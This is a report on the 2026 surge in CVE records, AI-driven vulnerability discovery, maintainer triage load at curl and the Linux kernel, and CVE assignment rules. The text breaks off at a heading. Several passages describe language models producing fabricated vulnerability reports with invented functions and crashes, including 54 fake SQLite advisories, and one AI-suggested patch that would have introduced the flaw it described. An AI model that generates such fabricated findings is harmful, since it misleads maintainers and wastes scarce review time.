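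Counts of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November 2026 vary. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) gives 1,093, *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) gives about 1,090, and *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 1,235. Muncaster calls this a record, although October's release was larger by every count. Childs found Microsoft's totals confusing and asked whether the exact number still matters. A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month. Even so, its October 2026 release made up only about 8 per cent of the CVE records published that month.

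### Why the count can rise without more flaws

More organisations now assign CVE numbers. In a review of 2024, Gamblin lists 433 CNAs. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) put the number at 480 in October 2025, and by February 2026 there were 506. Five CNAs published 44 per cent of all records in 2024, and two of those five, Patchstack and Wordfence, specialise in the website software WordPress and its add-ons. Both became CNAs in June 2021, according to Jericho's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026), a draft introduction to a report by the security firm Flashpoint.

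The Linux kernel shows how much a change of policy can raise CVE counts without a matching rise in bugs. From 2006 to 2018 the kernel received 1,005 CVE numbers, or about 77 a year. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) recounts Greg KH's argument that these covered only a small fraction of its security fixes. The kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and published 4,325 records that year, about 56 times the earlier yearly average. It assigns numbers liberally, on the grounds that almost any kernel bug might turn out to affect security, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) notes that its definition now extends beyond security. The kernel's 2024 records equal 38 per cent of the rise in the worldwide total between 2023 and 2024.

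CNAs also publish in batches. Jericho says the kernel team publishes nothing for days or weeks and then releases many records together. The number of records without a severity score rose from 199 in April 2024 to 557 in May. Such a batch may explain the rise, because kernel records can start without a score, as Copy Fail's did. In 2026 part of the increase came from GitHub, which was giving numbers to older security advisories. Gamblin named this campaign as one of two sources that might slow down. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) says FIRST also listed a 3,119 per cent rise (about 32-fold) in one stream of CVEs among the causes.

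Some flaws have more than one record. Jericho accuses some researchers of "farming" numbers, for example by requesting a separate number for each lightly altered copy of a hobby program. Flaws in home routers can also be recorded twice, because two reports can describe the same flaw in terms of different parts of the code. Other records describe bugs with no security effect, and a few describe flaws that do not exist.

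Jericho estimates how many CVE records are surplus by comparing the 48,175 records of 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that Flashpoint's own database, VulnDB, tracked in the same period. Jericho concludes that at least 4,000 records do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Some of the gap may instead exist because a record published in 2025 can describe a flaw that became public years earlier. Flashpoint also has an interest in showing that VulnDB is better than the free CVE database. Still, the two counts can move in opposite directions. Jericho's yearly figures, which appear to be VulnDB's, fell by 591 between 2021 and 2022, while CVE records rose by 24 per cent.

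### Fixes that never get a number

The count also misses flaws. VulnDB holds more than 116,000 vulnerabilities without a CVE number, roughly one for every three CVE records in early 2026. Others are in no database because developers fixed them without telling anyone that the change affected security.

Dong and colleagues examined such silent fixes in *What Lies Beneath* (2025), a large study of security-relevant code changes in open-source projects. The changes had never received a CVE number or gone through coordinated disclosure, and often had no security advisory either. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the original study, summarize its findings in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*. They write that a substantial share of the real repair work takes place outside the public reporting system. Their summary gives no percentage, so it cannot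 be used to correct the yearly totals.

*Fixseeker* (2025) analysed 11,900 vulnerability-fixing code changes in six programming languages. It uses "silent" in a weaker sense, to describe a fix whose accompanying note does not mention security. Guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend leaving security out of the note so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before users can update. Such a fix may still get a CVE record later, as the fix for Copy Fail did.

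*Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 bug bounty reports that concerned open-source software and had no CVE number. In 70 per cent of them, nobody gave a reason for the missing number. In 20.4 per cent somebody said a fix already existed, and in 13.2 per cent somebody had asked for a number without getting an answer. Only 9.6 per cent included a comment that the flaw posed little threat. The categories overlap. The study selected only reports without a number, so it cannot show how common such reports are.

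If maintainers start requesting CVE numbers for fixes they would once have made silently, the count rises even if they find no more flaws than before. Ding and colleagues point out that a language model may have seen an old silent fix in public code and present the flaw as a new discovery, with no CVE record to show that it was already known.

### Estimating AI's share

Many vulnerability records name the finder, and some also name an AI tool. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI in the first half of 2026, according to TechInformed. That is 3 per cent of the records published in those months. The true share is probably well above this, because finders don't have to mention AI and flaws that vendors find in their own products may carry no credit. A credit can also overstate the tool's role if a person chose the target and worked out which of the many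 possible flaws the tool reported were real.

Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026) tried to use public credits to check the AI company Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find vulnerabilities on its own, and began giving selected organisations early access under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's policy gives vendors 90 days before publication, with a possible extension of 45, so the first findings had to be public by early September. Sonatype calculated that unless confirmed AI finds increased about 50-fold by then, the claim was inflated. This would not be a fair test, because a vendor can publish a flaw without mentioning AI, or fix it silently, and either would keep the confirmed number low even if Anthropic's claim were true.

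Comparing organisations that use advanced AI with those that do not avoids the need for credits. VulnCheck found that Apache, a large open-source foundation in Project Glasswing, had published over 170 per cent more CVEs than a year before. But Apache also received $1.5 million from Anthropic to help its maintainers cope, and organisations that join such a programme may have been planning to search harder anyway. Mosk tries to address this with a causal estimate for the participating firms. A large increase can also come from outside an organisation. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports across GitHub quadrupled in the first quarter of 2026, before the Mythos announcement, while the number of people reporting more than doubled. A good part of that rise therefore came from more people taking part. They may well have used AI, but the figures do not show whether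 they did.

To exclude less reliable submissions, Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity records from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle and the Linux project. Their highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement on 7 April was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Comparison with the figures for all CNAs suggests that these organisations contributed about four fifths of the worldwide increase in such records between March and July. This share is approximate because severity scores change after publication and Epoch AI made the two counts at different times. Even so, the early part of the surge came largely from widely used software.

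The timing of disclosures can also mislead. Microsoft published an unusually large release a week after the announcement, but told CRN that it did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). It had credited one flaw to an Anthropic researcher using Claude. Partners may also have found flaws with Mythos before 7 April, and flaws found afterwards could stay under embargo for months. OpenAI released models with similar abilities on 23 April and 7 May, so the dates cannot separate one company's effect from another's.

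The growth rate of reported flaws has also changed with no obvious link to AI. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to the monthly counts since 2017, allowing the growth rate to change at certain points. It found that growth sped up in October 2022, before AI tools could have been responsible.

Estimates of AI's share based on credit lines and on timing differ widely for the same months. If the count for the first half of 2026 had grown by 20 per cent on the year before, as the yearly total did in 2025, CNAs would have published about 28,300 records. They published 34,903, so 19 per cent of the records were above the trend, while VulnCheck could link 3 per cent to AI. By the end of November, the excess had grown to 52 per cent of the year's records. The excess is neither an upper nor a lower limit on AI's share, because some of it comes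 from backfilling and changed habits, and AI also found some of the flaws within the trend.

Companies that find flaws can report discoveries that outsiders cannot see. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) wrote that its own staff had found a greater share of that month's flaws than usual, many of them with AI, but it gave no percentage. By October it credited language models with the high volume of discoveries. Anthropic said that its staff and partners had used Mythos to identify more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity bugs by 22 May. All CNAs together published only 5,808 records with those ratings in April and May. Unless many of the bugs shared records or later received lower ratings, thousands of them were still waiting for a fix or for publication. Both companies sell AI products and gain from impressive results, and their figures may not count the same thing as CVE records do.

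The severity of flaws found in the AI era is also hard to judge. In Epoch AI's data, the share of records rated critical rose from 8.3 per cent in 2025 to 10.6 per cent in 2026, but Trend Micro reports that the critical share has roughly halved. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of score, since Epoch AI uses the CNA's rating where there is one and other analysts may rely on NIST's. Comparisons with older records are even less reliable, because about half of those from early 2022 have no score in Epoch AI's data.

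### What a rising count implies about the vulnerability stock

Most of the additional records in 2026 probably describe flaws that already existed, since the amount of software in the world did not double that year. Microsoft said that AI was finding more flaws, mostly of familiar types, in code its staff had already studied closely. This is good evidence that earlier searches missed many flaws, but it does not show how many remain.

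Two hypothetical cases show how the same number of records can come from very different numbers of flaws. If software in use contains 500,000 flaws and finders report 30 per cent of them in a year, they produce 150,000 records. If it contains 5 million flaws and they report 3 per cent, they also produce 150,000. The counts differ only from the second year. If the same effort finds the same share of the remaining flaws and no new ones are added, finders produce 105,000 records that year in the first case and 145,500 in the second.

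In practice, effort and the ability of the tools both change. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, but one month's fall could reflect holidays, a shortage of people to test fixes, or which fixes were ready. Vendors usually publish a flaw when they have a patch, so the count depends on their capacity to write patches as well as how many flaws they know about. A vendor could publish the same number every month while its backlog of unpublished findings grows.

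Repeated searches of one program with the same tool would be more informative, because finding fewer flaws each time would suggest that the tool was running out of flaws it could detect. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has said that each round of AI scanning turns up new bugs, according to DefectDojo, which sells tools for managing such findings. If each round uses a better model, that could continue even as the number of remaining flaws falls. Researchers could also work out when each flaw entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, and see whether old flaws are becoming rarer. Epoch AI's counts can't be used for this because they include only the date on which a CNA published each flaw.

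## Checking whether reports are real at maintainers, bug bounties and CERT/CC

A flaw usually enters the CVE count only after someone has confirmed that it is real. In open-source software, this checking is done by maintainers, who look after a program's code and are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, has documented the work in unusual detail. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

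### What a maintainer does with a report

A report to curl normally starts as a private message on HackerOne, a platform through which companies and software projects receive reports and often pay for them. Stenberg described the next steps in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Members of the security team, which had seven people at the time, triage the report by studying the claim, running the reporter's test code and asking questions. Most reports fail at this stage. Some describe ordinary bugs, which the team moves to its public bug tracker. For the few that remain, the team agrees on a severity with the reporter and writes a fix, an advisory and a CVE record.

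| Step at curl | Stated time |
|---|---|
| First reply | Within an hour on average |
| Reproducing the problem and judging its impact | Hours to several days |
| Writing the fix | "Usually quick" once the team has confirmed the flaw |
| Waiting for the next release | Up to 56 days |
| Advance notice to Linux distributions | About a week before the release |

The longest wait is the team's deliberate delay in publishing a flaw until the next regular release, unless the flaw is serious. The team adds fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws to the public code early so that they get more testing, but doesn't mention security. It holds back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before the release. Only two of about eighty flaws confirmed in the previous five years were that serious.

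Working time is scarcer than calendar time. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. Some of them might have only three hours a week for curl. In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he put the time at hours to days per issue and noted that better reports take longer to assess.

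### From false reports to valid ones

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. By July 2025 the programme had led to 81 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $90,000. Over its whole life, about one report in seven was valid, but in the first half of 2025 the share was only about 5 per cent. About 20 per cent of that year's reports were what Stenberg called "AI slop": fluent text, written by a language model, about a flaw that did not exist. One report named a function that was not in curl, and included an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened.

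Such reports take time to reject because they look like good ones. Ding and colleagues point out that clear, well-organised writing used to be a useful sign of careful analysis, but language models have made it nearly useless as a filter. Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in January 2026, and it closed on 1 February.

curl had dropped HackerOne along with its bounty, but returned in March because GitHub's reporting tools were not good enough. From then on, false reports were no longer a problem, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The share of reports that were confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to 15 or 16 per cent, slightly above its 2024 level, while reports arrived about twice as fast as in 2025. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In October it received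 about ten a day for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. By then, all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026).

The Linux kernel's security list went through the same two phases. Willy Tarreau, who helps to handle the kernel's reports, described them in a comment that Willison (2026) republished on 3 April. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the following year this rose to about ten a week, and the extra reports were all AI slop. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to help.

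GitHub noticed the improvement later. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub told a conference in August that the company had received many inaccurate AI-written reports in the first four months of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Most reports since then had been valid, she said, but the bad ones had become harder to spot. She added that a maintainer may find it easier to accept a doubtful report and "fix" the code than to prove the report wrong.

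According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. So a well-staffed organisation can quickly deal with hundreds of vulnerabilities that it finds in its own product. Many open-source projects have far fewer staff than Mozilla, and they receive their reports from strangers who do not coordinate with each other.

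The lack of coordination leads to duplicates. Tarreau wrote that every day the kernel list now received reports of the same bug from two different people, which had never happened before. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, in May the creator of Linux called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of the duplicates. People spent their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed weeks earlier. The kernel's documentation now warns that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. This suggests that the rediscovery rate is now higher than the 2017 studies found, at least for flaws that common AI tools can find.

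The bounty platform HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid people for finding flaws in curl and other open-source software. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* links the pause to the widening gap between how fast people find flaws and how fast maintainers fix them.

### The cost of confirming one real flaw

The time a team spends checking reports depends on how many it receives each week (R), how many working hours each one takes (t) and what share of them describe a real vulnerability (v).

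Hours per week = R × t

Real flaws per week = R × v

Hours per real flaw = t / v

R cancels out in the last line, so a team that receives twice as many reports of the same quality works twice as long but spends the same time per real flaw.

The example below uses curl's rates and assumes that 3.5 people each spend an hour on every report. The first row uses figures for July 2025. The second uses figures for spring 2026 and is consistent with Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026, which describes a week when seven reports arrived and the team confirmed one. The third shows the effect if the better reports take three times as long to check.

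| Case | Reports a week | Share valid | Hours a week | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many false reports | 2 | 5% | 7 | 70 |
| More valid reports | 7 | 15% | 24.5 | 23 |
| More valid reports, slower to check | 7 | 15% | 73.5 | 70 |

In the second case the team spends a third as many hours per real flaw as in the first, but three and a half times as many hours in total. Better reports are good for users but can still overwhelm the people who receive them. In the third case the team no longer saves time per flaw.

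If six members of the team each have three hours a week and Stenberg spends a 40-hour week only on reports, together they have 58 hours, enough for about 16 reports at 3.5 hours each. At October's peak of ten reports a day, they would have needed 245 hours a week.

The formula covers only the work up to confirmation. False reports need no more work once they are closed, but valid ones still have to be fixed. In 2026, about 43 per cent of the reports to curl described ordinary bugs. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly 60 per cent of reports needed a fix.

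Companies that scan their own code face the same problem. Stenberg's October slides include an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them all would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Checking only the 1,000 findings rated high severity would still cost about $36,000.

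### CERT/CC and CISA as coordinators

A maintainer or vendor can handle most reports directly with the finder. For cases that need a coordinator, CERT/CC uses VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform where the finder, the vendors and CERT/CC's staff can discuss a flaw privately and vendors can state whether it affects their products. CERT/CC cannot make vendors reply, and it published its note on Copy Fail without statements from most of them.

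Figures for CERT/CC's caseload in 2025 and 2026, or for the share of its reports that involve AI, are hard to find. The nearest available number comes from CISA, a separate organisation that also coordinates disclosures. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said at the same conference as Ficorilli that its vulnerability response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August 2026, clearly more than it had been a year earlier.

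The number of open cases rises when more cases arrive or when each one takes longer to close. At CISA, 380 open cases correspond to about four new ones a day if cases stay open for 90 days on average, or about eight a day if they stay open for 45. Cerkovnik said that reports to CISA were increasing, so the rise in arrivals explains at least part of the growth.

### Findings that AI companies have not yet disclosed

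Maintainers can only work on flaws that have been reported to them, and AI companies hold many more that are unreported. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on its dashboard. The dashboard covers open-source software but excludes flaws that partners in Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme, find in their own products. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) with the company's figures for 22 May. Some of the May figures come from a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which quotes an earlier version of the page.

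| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (rated high or critical by the model) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 of those | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Numbered | 88 of the patched flaws | 733 identifiers |

The 733 identifiers are 230 CVE numbers and 503 numbers for GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices in GitHub's database. One flaw can have both kinds of identifier.

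A candidate is a distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model has found but no one has yet checked. Six outside security firms do most of the checking, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. By November, about 28,400 candidates had been neither reviewed by a firm nor sent directly to a maintainer, assuming that none had gone through both routes.

The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had reached maintainers. At most, the difference of about 4,100 confirmed flaws was still waiting to be reported, since someone else had already reported some of them. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

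The other 3,225 reports, 63 per cent of the total, went to maintainers without the firms' check. Some maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which reach them sooner but leave them to do the checking.

Patching lags furthest behind. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 3,500 and the number of patched ones by 532, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. Reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458. At three patches a day, clearing them would take about four years even if Anthropic sent no more. This is too pessimistic for a forecast, because Anthropic misses some fixes that projects make without an advisory, and many of the reports were recent. However, Anthropic removed duplicates from its November total, so reports may have grown by more than these figures show.

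Anthropic also wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had disclosed. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it would leave out every bug that was taking longer.

#### The figures of 126 CVE records and 97 patches

Some trade reports give much lower numbers for the first half of 2026. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, writes that more than 23,000 findings led to only 126 published CVEs and that projects had patched only 97. The figure of 97 is from Anthropic's dashboard of 22 May, more than five weeks before the half-year ended. Callahan correctly compares it with the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by that date, which gives a patch rate of 6 per cent. Dividing 97 by 23,000 gives 0.4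 per cent, but that rate holds maintainers responsible for flaws that had not been reported to them.

The 126 CVEs appear to come from a separate count in VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year. They should not be combined with the 97 patches, because the figures have different dates and a patched flaw may have a GitHub advisory instead of a CVE number. By November the patch rate had doubled to 12 per cent.

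#### Real bugs and real vulnerabilities

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Maintainers may take a different view of the same kind of finding, as curl's experience with a related Anthropic service suggests. The service scans open-source projects that sign up for it, and on 5 November it sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reported the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

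- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong.

About 91 per cent of the findings pointed to a real problem, close to the firms' rate, but the maintainers judged only 11 per cent to be vulnerabilities. This was one small batch from a program that many people and tools had already searched, and the curl project had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that maintainers would accept all 6,009 of Anthropic's confirmed findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that the confirmed share includes findings that a maintainer may decline to fix.

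An audit of curl by the security firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, had a similar outcome. The firm reported 22 issues, and the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by 12 June 2026, when Stenberg sent his weekly email.

VulnCheck expects other researchers with AI tools to discover many of the undisclosed flaws in the meantime, and asks how many of them attackers will find and use first. The kernel receives duplicate reports every day, so this is a realistic concern. But withholding a finding protects users while no attacker knows of it, and sending thousands at once to maintainers who cannot read them would not get them fixed. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they need time to design patches.

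### Reports that arrive with a patch

If writing patches takes most of the time, AI-written patches should shorten the queue. Figures from Anthropic, which sells a scanning and repair tool, offer some support for this. Business customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release, compared with 97 known patches from Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic says these customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The difference therefore reflects who owns the code as much as the quality of the patches.

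According to Stenberg, the slow part at curl is understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, and a ready-made patch doesn't answer that question. Several of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner came with patches. Some were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still open.

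A bad patch can also do damage. In the finding that was completely wrong, the suggested change would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that introduced the flaw the report warned about. A maintainer who followed Ficorilli's shortcut and accepted the change to save time would have made curl less secure. Ding and colleagues review older studies in which language models removed a flaw's symptom but left its cause, or added a new weakness. Those studies tested models that are now well out of date, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens today.

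Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that whenever curl announces fixes, researchers feed them to AI tools to look for similar mistakes or cases the fixes missed. One hurried fix can therefore lead to several new reports.

The best results at curl have come from people who report flaws and then keep helping the project. Over about a year, engineers at the security firm Aisle used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published CVEs, more than any other group or person has found in curl. Aisle's staff have also written several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg (2026) credits skilled people as well as accurate tools for these results in *A curl audit by Aisle*. Few projects can expect that much attention from one company.

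### Limits on submissions

curl tried several ways to keep false reports out before it ended the bounty, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form asked reporters to declare any use of AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming discouraged some people, but not enough. Stenberg also considered charging a fee, refundable for good reports, but thought it hostile for an open project.

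False reports dropped off soon after the bounty closed. Ending the payments was probably only part of the reason, because the kernel's reports had begun to improve a month earlier and GitHub saw the same change across many projects. Better AI models are a more likely common cause. Ending the bounty did not reduce the total number of reports, which kept rising.

In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg announced the pause in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) so that the maintainers could rest after four months of heavy pressure. Users had to wait two more weeks for the next release, which curl delayed to leave time for whatever had piled up. Reports were still arriving slowly in late August, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 23 August 2026, but the pause had not changed how many flaws people were finding, and reports reached their peak of ten a day in October.

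Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90 per cent of its reports in recent years fell below high severity, so few now need private handling. Outsiders can help assess a report, check the fix and write the advisory. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers have slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw. In his weekly email of 14 November 2026, he wrote that the team had 18 CVEs waiting for the next release, all open to public comment.

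curl cannot simply refuse minor flaws. Under the CVE Program's rules a finder can appeal, and another organisation may then assign the number. The team can, however, be stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. AI tools often combine curl's many options in ways that no real application would, and Stenberg sees no benefit to users in numbering the resulting faults. A strict threshold saves work for everyone downstream, from NIST's analysts to the administrators who install the fix. The risk is that a bug someone dismissed as unrealistic turns out to matter in a program the maintainers have never seen.

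### More maintainers and automated triage

The Linux kernel project added people to handle its reports, and it now fixes far more flaws. It used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE numbers per release and was approaching 2,000 in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Most were of lower priority, often in old or obscure hardware drivers, and the kernel team assigns CVE numbers liberally. Still, the nearly fourfold rise shows that a large project with many paid contributors can expand its capacity considerably within a year.

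Smaller projects depend on whoever will fund them. In the worked example, one extra person working 40 hours a week could check about 11 more reports. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process reports. Some of curl's maintainers sell support, which pays for part of their time but adds other duties. In August Stenberg spent a week adapting 93 vulnerability fixes to three older versions of curl for paying customers.

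AI could take over some of the sorting, and CISA is looking at how to automate parts of its triage. But the models are less reliable at judging severity than at finding real vulnerabilities. Of the 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 91 per cent as real but only 62 per cent as high or critical. Sorting a queue by the model's ratings would still put many of the serious reports near the top, along with several hundred that were less severe or not real.

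Models have become better at demonstrating bugs. Stenberg says that reports now often include a good reproducer, a small test that triggers the problem, and that writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a finder's work. Before anyone spends time on a report, a project could run its test automatically and set the report aside if the test doesn't trigger the problem. This would have caught the invented crashes of 2025, but it would help less with curl's present queue, where most of the bugs are real and a person still has to decide whether they could harm users.

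## Assigning CVE numbers when AI companies report flaws in bulk

Once a maintainer or vendor has confirmed a flaw, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can give it a CVE number. Issuing the number is easy, but a CNA that did not write the software often cannot test whether the flaw exists. As a result, dozens of invented flaws received CVE numbers in July 2026, the same month Anthropic became a CNA.

### Who assigns the number

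Under CVE Program rules in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA whose scope fits best has the right of first refusal on assigning a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not reply within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds that the flaw is real, it must direct another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. In theory, a public flaw should therefore wait no more than about six days.

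The rules set no fixed deadline for requests about flaws that are still private. CNAs must answer these requests in a "timely manner", and the rules only recommend that they publish their expected response times.

A CNA should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope that is public or soon will be. If it cannot decide after a genuine effort, it should assign one anyway, so that people discussing the issue have a name for it. This default was sensible when a plausible report took skill and time to write, but it is riskier now that a language model can produce one in seconds.

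A published record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. Since August, a CNA has been allowed to leave out the type until it knows enough to state it. The rules recommend listing fixed versions but neither require nor recommend a severity score, so Copy Fail's first record could be published without one.

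Requests that no other CNA covers usually go to MITRE, although Red Hat (2025) is also a CNA of last resort for the group of CNAs it oversees. MITRE prefers to hear from the software's maker, but anyone can use its web form. The requester must identify what is affected, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. MITRE then looks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical". It expects most of these flaws to be in software with few users, so it tries to cover many flaws instead of researching each in depth.

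### Disputes and rejections

Anyone can dispute a CNA's decision, first with the CNA and then with its Root. An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* gave the CNA three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five to decide it. If a CNA refuses to number a flaw and the dispute succeeds, MITRE can assign the number itself, but the case waits in the same queue as every other request.

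The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* for 7 January 2026 describe a dispute between a vendor's CNA and a second CNA, acting for a researcher, over whether a flaw was a vulnerability. After MITRE brought the two together, the second CNA published the record. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, wrote that a reporter similarly went to MITRE after curl refused to assign a CVE number. Even an unsuccessful dispute takes time that a small team could have spent on other reports.

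After publication, a CNA can reject a record or mark it as "disputed", and must explain either step. Some records stay disputed permanently. In October 2025 the CVE Program's board discussed letting a group with several perspectives make the final decision, according to that month's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. Other board members preferred to keep both sides' views on the record.

### How long requests wait

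Requests can wait at the maker's CNA, at a Root or at MITRE, but figures for these queues are hard to find. MITRE acknowledges that 2026 has brought "substantial challenges", largely because of AI, but doesn't give the number of open requests or a typical wait. At an online forum held by the CVE Program (2026) on 30 July, participants also named CVE assignment as one of the stages under pressure.

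Maintainers have reported delays in getting CVE numbers. In *How to request CVE numbers?*, a June 2026 mailing-list message, Holt (2026) quotes Christian Brabandt, who had waited up to three weeks for a final assignment and thought the people handling requests were swamped. Holt had also experienced delays, and had recently submitted 13 requests for a single program. These accounts don't establish how common waits of several weeks are.

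MITRE planned three improvements for the second half of 2026. It wants to collect better information at the start, use more technology in triage, and verify when a request comes from the software's maker so that it can process those requests faster. This verification would help makers that are not CNAs but would do little for independent finders.

AI companies' findings have so far used few CVE numbers. By 2 November, 230 had been assigned to flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, and about 95 of these were publicly listed. The rest were for findings still under embargo or records that the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) had not yet published. If all 6,009 findings that Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed received a number, they would equal about 5.5 per cent of the 109,348 records that CNAs published between 1 January and 5 December 2026. That is manageable for the program as a whole, but could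 be a heavy load for one CNA if the findings arrived together.

### The invented SQLite flaws

In late July 2026, someone published 55 security advisories in a new GitHub repository. Many concerned SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, a 30 July report for the security firm JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the advisories were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but with unverified details.

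Of the six flaws that Berger examined in detail, three had critical scores and three had high ones, although Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* on 4 August that JFrog had found six critical flaws to be fictitious. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that the repository described several dozen CVEs, only some of which had appeared on the CVE Program's site, so it is also inexact to speak of 55 published CVE records.

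Berger compared the six advisories with SQLite's source code, built the versions they named and ran the supplied test code. None of the tests triggered the claimed fault. Two advisories relied on functions that did not exist in the affected version, and one cited line 3,555 of a file that had 2,706 lines. Another credited the fix to a release in which the developers had not changed the file. JFrog also ran the advisories through an AI detector, which classified them as machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, so the references to missing code are much better evidence that the flaws were invented.

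The records nevertheless reached the NVD with high scores, and CISA's enrichment programme agreed with the critical ratings, according to Berger. Red Hat rated one of the nonexistent flaws 10 out of 10, then lowered the score to 7.6 a day later.

Some specialists noticed the problem quickly. On 28 July a Red Hat package maintainer dismissed two of the records as "completely bogus", less than five hours after Vipul Nair (2026) opened a tracking entry for one of them. SQLite's lead developer warned users the next day in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026). MITRE rejected the whole batch on 31 July. SQLite has many expert users, though, and an invented flaw in an obscure program might go unnoticed for much longer.

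#### Which checks were missing

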